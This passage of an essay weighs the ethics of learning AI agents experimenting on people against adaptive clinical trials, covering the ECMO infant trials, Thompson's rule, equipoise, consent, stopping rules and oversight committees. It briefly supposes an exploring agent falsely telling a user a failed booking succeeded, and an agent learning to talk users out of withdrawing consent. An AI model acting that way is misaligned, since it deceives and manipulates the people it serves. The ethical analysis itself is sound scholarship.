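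Meyer's ethical argument doesn't depend on how this dispute ends, because an inconsistent objection to tests is inconsistent however few people hold it. But the argument assumes two options, each acceptable as a policy for everyone. Posters and badges meet that condition, as does an agent that picks among messages a dietician has approved. An agent that makes up its own actions may try something no one would accept as a policy, such as telling a user that a failed booking went through. The comparison with an untested policy can't justify that action, because nobody would have been entitled to impose it as a policy either.

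Treating every experiment as suspect also has a practical danger. Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* quotes the 2019 paper's warning that policymakers who expect objections may give up testing or do it in secret. A company that wants to avoid a scandal could do the same.

### Consent when nobody can list the actions

The Belmont commission expected researchers to tell people about the procedures, purposes, risks and expected benefits, and about their right to ask questions and withdraw. When an agent explores, no one can describe all the procedures in advance, but people can still agree to limits on them. The owner of a household robot might let it experiment with where it puts things, provided that it moves no faster than 0.25 metres per second while anyone is in the room, never handles knives or hot pans, and stops exploring after 30 days.

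Such consent is informed only if something other than the learned policy enforces the limits. A speed limiter that the policy can't override gives the owner something definite to accept or refuse, while an assurance that the robot will try not to hurt them does not. The limits also have to cover combinations of actions, such as the total number of reminders an app sends in a day.

The commission suggested that researchers tell people what a "reasonable volunteer" would want to know, which is more than a patient needs to know about ordinary care. For a learning agent, this would include how often it explores and who benefits. Rethinking Clinical Trials, summarising a talk by Meyer, suggests that researchers comparing two treatments tell patients in simple words that nobody knows which is better, and ask whether they would help find out. With an exploring agent, researchers would also have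 to say that nobody knows exactly what it will try.

People forget what they were told at the start, so they also need to know when the agent is exploring. A light that turns on while a robot explores would let people keep their distance. In an app, announcing each trial could change how people react and spoil the result, but the app can still display a notice that some of this month's messages are tests.

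When a person withdraws, the developer has to stop the experiments as well as the data collection, and so has to keep an older, tested policy available, much like the baseline of a conservative bandit. McKee adds that consent forms should say when it becomes impossible to remove a person's data, which for a trained model may be as soon as the next update. The agent should have no part in asking people to stay, because if its reward depends on their reactions, it could learn to talk them out of leaving.

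A stopping rule specifies in advance what result ends the exploration. For minor annoyances, a developer can stop when complaints reach a set rate. Rates work badly for serious injuries, because a lack of injuries does little to show that the risk is low. If the true risk were 3 in 1,000 per trial, a developer would still have a 5% chance of seeing no injury in 1,000 trials (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To be 95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without an injury. It makes more sense to stop after a single serious injury or near miss and investigate before continuing.

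Debriefing can make up for some of what people could not know in advance. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends it for sensitive experiments where telling people beforehand would distort the results, and advises researchers to run these on platforms they control. Debriefing normally follows a study, but a learning agent may never stop learning, so its developer would have to debrief people at intervals. An app could record which messages it sent as experiments and show each user a list once a month. This doesn't help passers-by, who get no consent form, list or way to withdraw, so for them the limits have to be strict enough to be acceptable without consent.

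The European Union's AI Act of 2024 turned some of these ideas into law. It sets conditions for testing certain high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants, on people before release. The developer must submit a plan to a national authority and, outside some police uses, obtain informed consent. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their personal data deleted. The test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. It must be possible to reverse or ignore the system's decisions. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing many of the Act's other duties for high-risk systems.

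These conditions apply to temporary tests, not to a product that keeps learning from its customers after release. The developer of a high-risk product that keeps learning can describe the permitted changes in the assessment required before sale. A substantial change beyond that description requires a new assessment. These rules limit how the agent may change but don't require users' consent, and most news feeds and chatbots are not on the high-risk list.

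## What clinical trials say about experimenting while learning

In a standard clinical trial, researchers assign patients to treatments at random, usually with equal odds, and keep those odds until the end. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but keeping the odds equal means that half of the patients continue to get a treatment that may already look worse.

In 1933, W. R. Thompson proposed giving each new patient a treatment with a probability equal to the probability, based on the results so far, that this treatment is the better one. He never tried the rule on patients. Berry (2025), in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, quotes Thompson's hope of saving people "otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment".

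Suppose doctors know nothing about treatments A and B, so each success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If A helps the first patient, its expected success rate rises to 2/3. B's rate is still equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the chance that A is better is also 2/3, and the next patient gets A with that probability. The table continues the example.

| Results so far | Chance that the next patient gets A |
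|---|---|
| None | 1/2 |
| A succeeds once | 2/3 |
| A succeeds once, B fails once | 5/6 |
| A succeeds twice, B fails once | 9/10 |
| A succeeds twice and fails once, B fails once | 4/5 |

After only three patients, the odds are nine to one, though the doctors still have very little evidence.

Statisticians call methods of this kind response-adaptive randomisation. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that it remains rare in medicine, while Thompson's version has become very popular in machine learning. Search engines, for example, use Thompson's version to choose advertisements. Medical researchers' reluctance to use response-adaptive randomisation goes back largely to one trial of 12 newborns.

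### Eleven infants and one

Some newborns get too little oxygen because too little blood flows through their lungs. In the early 1980s, doctors believed that at least 80% of infants with severe cases died on conventional treatment, which relied on intensive ventilation. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) takes over the work of the heart and lungs by drawing blood out of the body, adding oxygen and returning it. Several hospitals had reported that more than 80% of infants survived with it, but none had compared it with conventional treatment in a randomised trial.

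Robert Bartlett and colleagues at the University of Michigan wanted such a comparison but had ethical concerns about assigning the treatments with equal odds. *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) describes the adaptive rule they used instead, which works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for each treatment. For each infant, the researchers draw a ball, give the matching treatment and put the ball back. If the infant survives, they add a ball for the same treatment, and if the infant dies, they add one for the other.

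The first infant got ECMO and survived, which raised the odds of the next infant getting ECMO to 2 to 1. The second got conventional treatment and died, which raised them to 3 to 1. The next eight all got ECMO and survived. Given those results, the chance of drawing ECMO eight times in a row was 3/4 × 4/5 × … × 10/11, or 3/11, so such a lopsided trial was not especially unlikely. Two more infants got ECMO after the planned ten and also survived. In the results published in 1985, all 11 infants given ECMO survived and the one given conventional treatment died.

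Few sceptics changed their minds. The one infant on conventional treatment was also the sickest in the study. Even if conventional treatment saved 80% of such infants, a single patient would still have a one in five chance of dying. The researchers said that survival at their hospital had been 20% or less before ECMO, but they published no data on those earlier patients. Another hospital reported at the same time that all 15 of its infants had survived on a modified form of ventilation.

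The design worked as the researchers intended. They had calculated that if the survival rates differed by at least 40 percentage points, ten infants would be enough to identify the better treatment 95% of the time. But Ware and a colleague pointed out that if the treatments were equally good, the same design would favor ECMO half of the time. Choosing a treatment after so few patients can therefore leave doctors elsewhere with little reason to trust the result.

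### Four deaths in Boston

Ware and colleagues at two Harvard hospitals decided that the evidence did not justify routine use of ECMO, which carried a risk of brain haemorrhage. They also expected a new trial to show a large difference, because 11 of 13 severely ill infants had died at their hospitals in 1982 and 1983. They therefore assigned infants to either treatment with equal odds only until four had died in one group, after which every infant would get the other treatment.

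| Phase | Survived with ECMO | Survived with conventional treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 9 of 9 | 6 of 10 |
| ECMO for everyone | 19 of 20 | – |

Four of the ten infants on conventional treatment died. At the overall ECMO survival rate of 28 in 29, fewer than one death would be expected in a group that size. By this rough estimate, random assignment led to three or four additional deaths. All four infants who died had come from other hospitals, and the groups were too small to rule out that these infants were unusually ill.

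The trial also showed why a comparison group was useful. Six of the ten infants on conventional treatment survived, far more than doctors had expected. The 13 earlier cases came from a search for subgroups with high mortality, so they probably made conventional treatment look worse than it was.

When random assignment stopped, the difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and some colleagues thought the researchers should have continued. Ware calculated that even someone who began with no preference would by then have put the chance that ECMO was worse at only 1%, and he concluded that further random assignment would be hard to defend. In a reply printed with Ware's paper, Donald Berry argued that the Michigan trial and earlier cases were already convincing, so assigning anyone to conventional treatment had been unethical from the start.

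In both trials, researchers asked for consent only from the parents of infants assigned to ECMO, to spare parents the distress of agreeing to an operation that their child might not get. But the Boston researchers did not tell the parents of the ten infants on conventional treatment about the study. Two ethics boards had approved this, though Ware acknowledged that it raised difficult questions. The Boston researchers had also thought that a small trial did not need an outside board to follow the results, and Ware later wrote that one might have helped with the hardest decisions.

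According to *Pediatric ECMO Research*, both trials caused controversy over random assignment and consent, and British researchers ran another trial in the 1990s. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease* cites a review that pooled four trials and found survival rates of 77% with ECMO and 44% without it. Bartlett's team had therefore picked the right treatment. At those rates, one in three infants who went without ECMO during the years of doubt died for lack of it.

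Robertson and colleagues write that the controversy largely kept adaptive randomisation out of trials for the next 20 years. It has since returned in some prominent trials, including I-SPY 2 for breast cancer, REMAP-CAP for pneumonia and endTB for tuberculosis.

### Whether fewer patients get the worse treatment

Berry thinks that treating a patient well during a trial matters as much as treating one well afterwards. In Berry's example, four patients arrive one after another, and doctors know nothing about the two available treatments. A plan that ignores the results as they come in succeeds with half of the patients on average, while the best plan that adapts to them succeeds with 56%. With 100 patients, the best adaptive plan succeeds with 65%, close to the 67% that doctors would achieve if they knew the better treatment from the start.

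At the survival rates in the pooled ECMO trials, 77% with the better treatment and 44% with the other, shifting the odds of assignment toward the better treatment could save about ten lives per 100 infants. About 40 would die if the infants were split evenly between the treatments, compared with about 30 if 80 of them got the better one.

Berry also quotes Meurer and colleagues, who note that many patients join a trial hoping for better care, whatever researchers tell them. Shifting the odds of assignment toward the treatment that is doing better would bring their care closer to that hope.

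Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, points out that an adaptive trial can give the worse treatment to a smaller share of patients but a larger number of them. Uneven groups often make a comparison less precise, so an adaptive trial may need more people. If a trial with equal odds needs 100 patients, 50 get the worse treatment. If an adaptive trial needs 150 patients to be equally convincing and gives 35% of them the worse treatment, about 53 get it.

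How often this happens depends on the method and the treatments. Equal groups also aren't always the most informative. Robertson and colleagues give a formula for the split of patients that is most likely to detect a difference between two treatments. If 60% of patients recover on one treatment and 90% on the other, the formula assigns 62% of patients to the worse one. Learning fastest and treating participants best can therefore require opposite choices.

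Adaptive assignment can also shift patients toward the worse treatment. Robertson and colleagues simulated trials of 200 patients comparing two treatments with success rates of 25% and 35%. In about 14% of the trials that used Thompson's rule, over 20 more patients received the worse treatment than the better one. This happened in about 7% of trials when a coin toss decided each patient's treatment, and in 1% or less with several other adaptive methods. When the better treatment's success rate was 45%, it happened less often with Thompson's rule than with coin tosses. The risk is therefore greater when the treatments are more alike, but receiving the worse one also does less harm in that case.

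### What equipoise requires

Equipoise is uncertainty about which of the compared treatments is better. Doctors should not knowingly give anyone inferior care, so many ethicists accept random assignment only under equipoise. In 1987, Benjamin Freedman argued that the uncertainty has to exist among experts as a group. Under this view, a doctor who prefers one treatment may still take part in a trial if other competent doctors prefer the other.

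Sim focuses on a common defence of adaptive trials, which holds that each new result disturbs equipoise, so the odds of getting each treatment must change. But if the evidence favours treatment A strongly enough to lower a patient's chance of getting treatment B, it is unclear why anyone should still get B. The statistician Richard Royall argued that a doctor who accepts this reasoning must give A to the next patient, with no chance of B. Researchers would also have to explain why patients already on B should stay on it.

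The statistician Colin Begg went further in 2026 and called the method "explicitly unethical", according to Baas, Pin and colleagues in *Rejoinder* (2026). They reply that Begg wrongly takes equipoise to mean perfectly balanced uncertainty. Expert opinion is rarely split evenly, at the start of a trial or later. If 40% of experts prefer treatment B, they may give it to all of their own patients, so it can't be wrong for a trial to give a patient some chance of getting it. The ethical minimum is care that at least "a reasonable minority of experts" would recommend.

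This is a good answer to the charge that uneven odds are wrong in themselves, but it also weakens the original case for adaptive trials. If both treatments are acceptable and nobody yet knows which is better, a patient who gets A has no clear advantage over one who gets B. Hey (2019), in *Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics*, therefore warns researchers not to advertise changing odds as a benefit to participants. Hey thinks the benefit goes to the research system as a whole.

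Ethics board members also disagree about whether unequal odds of assignment to each treatment respect equipoise. In *Heterogeneous perception of the ethical legitimacy of unbalanced randomization*, 148 members rated their agreement with that claim at an average of 4.5 out of 10, and their answers varied widely.

### Early patients and what to tell them

The rejoinder does not resolve the problem that earlier patients get worse odds. In Berry's four-patient example, the first patient has a 50% chance of success and the later ones have 56% to 58%. Early users of a learning agent likewise bear more regret than later ones. Some patients could wait for better odds, but Sim notes that the sickest can't, and that waiting only works if someone else is treated first.

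Equal odds don't remove this inequality, because they treat everyone in the trial alike but postpone the benefit until it is over. The last participant has a 50% chance of getting the better treatment, while the first patient afterwards is almost certain to get it. The fairer choice depends partly on how many patients are still to come. Berry contrasts Tay–Sachs disease, which affects fewer than 50 newborns a year in the United States, with coronary artery disease, which kills about 380,000 people there a year. A large trial with fixed odds may be reasonable for coronary artery disease, but most of the people who could benefit from a Tay–Sachs trial's findings may be in the trial itself.

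Consent is difficult in any randomised trial. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* (Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues, 2023) describes a participant who could explain random assignment in theory but, when asked how their own treatment would be chosen, answered, "I hope it isn't by chance". Ethicists call this the therapeutic misconception, in which people assume that a trial will fit its treatment to their needs.

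Sim expects adaptive trials to worsen patients' misunderstanding of how treatments are assigned, because patients who hear that assignment depends on the trial's results may think it depends on their own condition. Meurer and colleagues disagree, but Sim has the better argument, since the odds of getting each treatment depend on how other patients did. Sim adds that researchers should tell new and existing participants whenever the odds change. But a patient who learns that the odds were nine to one for treatment A and then gets treatment B may well drop out, which distorts the comparison. Sim admits there is little direct evidence on how well patients understand changing odds.

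### Actions that no expert would defend

These disputes concern treatments that some competent doctors already favour. By the time of the Michigan trial, doctors had used ECMO on newborns for years. The Boston researchers compared two treatments, and an infant joined the trial about once every three weeks. Ethicists who defend adaptive trials and those who oppose them both assume such conditions.

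An exploring agent may try an action that no expert would recommend, such as a robot opening its gripper while holding a full kettle over someone's foot. Experts aren't divided about such an action, so equipoise can't justify it. The robot's own uncertainty can't justify it either, because equipoise concerns what competent people know, and an untrained robot is uncertain about nearly everything.

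An agent that picks randomly among all its actions will keep dropping kettles at a steady rate. An agent that follows Thompson's rule will drop them less and less often as evidence against the action builds up, but it will still drop the first few unless someone tells it in advance that the action is bad.

Oralytics, the toothbrushing app, is much closer to a clinical trial because its agent chose only between sending a message and not sending one, and a reasonable health worker might choose either. The arguments about adaptive trials, including the one about early users, apply almost unchanged to an agent like this.

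Clinical trials and online agents also differ in speed. Hey notes that adaptive trials work only if early results arrive quickly and reliably predict the final ones. In the ECMO trials, survival was clear within days or weeks, though brain damage could take longer to show. An online agent learns from clicks and ratings within minutes, so it can shift nearly everyone to an option before its slower harms, such as worse sleep or habits, appear.

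The protection also weakens as the number of future users grows. In a bandit problem, more exploration is worthwhile when more people will benefit later. The reasoning that protects participants in a trial for a rare disease, where few future patients would benefit, could justify a great deal of harm to the first few thousand users of a product that will reach a billion.

### Which safeguards carry over

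The most important safeguard in clinical trials is a minimum standard of care. Hey derives two requirements from equipoise: nobody should get less than competent care, and taking part should not systematically put anyone at a disadvantage. Developers can meet the first by letting an agent explore only among options that some experts would choose. This works for messages, lesson plans and approved doses, but not for a robot's individual movements, which are too numerous for experts to review. An arm with seven joints, each of which can move forward, move back or stay still, has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible moves at every moment and nearly 4.8 million combinations over two moments.

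For robots, experts have to approve limits on speed, force and distance instead. This is a weaker safeguard, because a robot can stay within all the limits and still put every cup in the oven.

Early cancer trials offer a way to set such limits. Heynemann and colleagues describe the usual method for a drug that people have never taken. Three patients get the lowest dose, and researchers watch for serious side effects before giving three more patients a higher one. Developers could raise a robot's permitted speed in the same way. The first patients often get too little of the drug to help them, and the first owners would similarly get a very slow robot.

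Stopping rules from clinical trials carry over to learning agents, except that an agent needs one limit for all its actions together. Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive versus fixed designs in confirmatory clinical trials*, recommend setting stopping rules for both benefit and futility, so that nobody suffers harm that the results have already made avoidable. The Boston rule allowed up to four deaths on each of two treatments, or eight in total. A robot allowed four serious injuries for each of its 2,187 moves could cause 8,748.

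Many trials have an independent data monitoring committee, whose members see the results during the trial and can recommend stopping it. Independent oversight would also suit a learning agent, since a company that profits from a rising reward has a conflict of interest in deciding when to stop. But while a committee can discuss each death in a trial that enrols an infant every three weeks, it can't review every action of an agent that takes millions a day. It would need to approve automatic limits in advance, check samples of the actions and have the power to switch exploration off.

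Such a committee would be freer to stop early than one overseeing a clinical trial. Baas and colleagues warn that a committee that departs from an adaptive trial's plan without a clear safety reason can make the results useless as evidence. A company that only wants a better product doesn't need trial-quality evidence, so it loses less by stopping early.

Compensation for injury should carry over too, because participants take risks for other people's benefit. The European Union requires its members to have compensation systems for drug trials. In the United States, the Common Rule requires researchers running riskier studies to say in the consent form whether they will compensate injuries, but doesn't require them to pay.

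A learning agent can record which of its actions were experiments, but the record won't always show who is owed money. In the earlier example of 10,000 interactions, 20 people had a bad experience after a random action, and about five of them would have had one anyway. Nobody can tell which five, so the simplest solution is to pay all 20. If the bad experiences were injuries and each person received $1,000, the total would be $20,000, or two cents for each of a million later users.

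Compensation usually covers injuries that a study causes, not the loss of a better treatment. The four infants who died in Boston got the standard care of the time, so their parents would probably have had no claim. Someone hit by an exploring robot would have a much clearer case than someone who got the less useful version of a health app. Either would first have to know they had been in an experiment, which the Boston parents did not know about their children.
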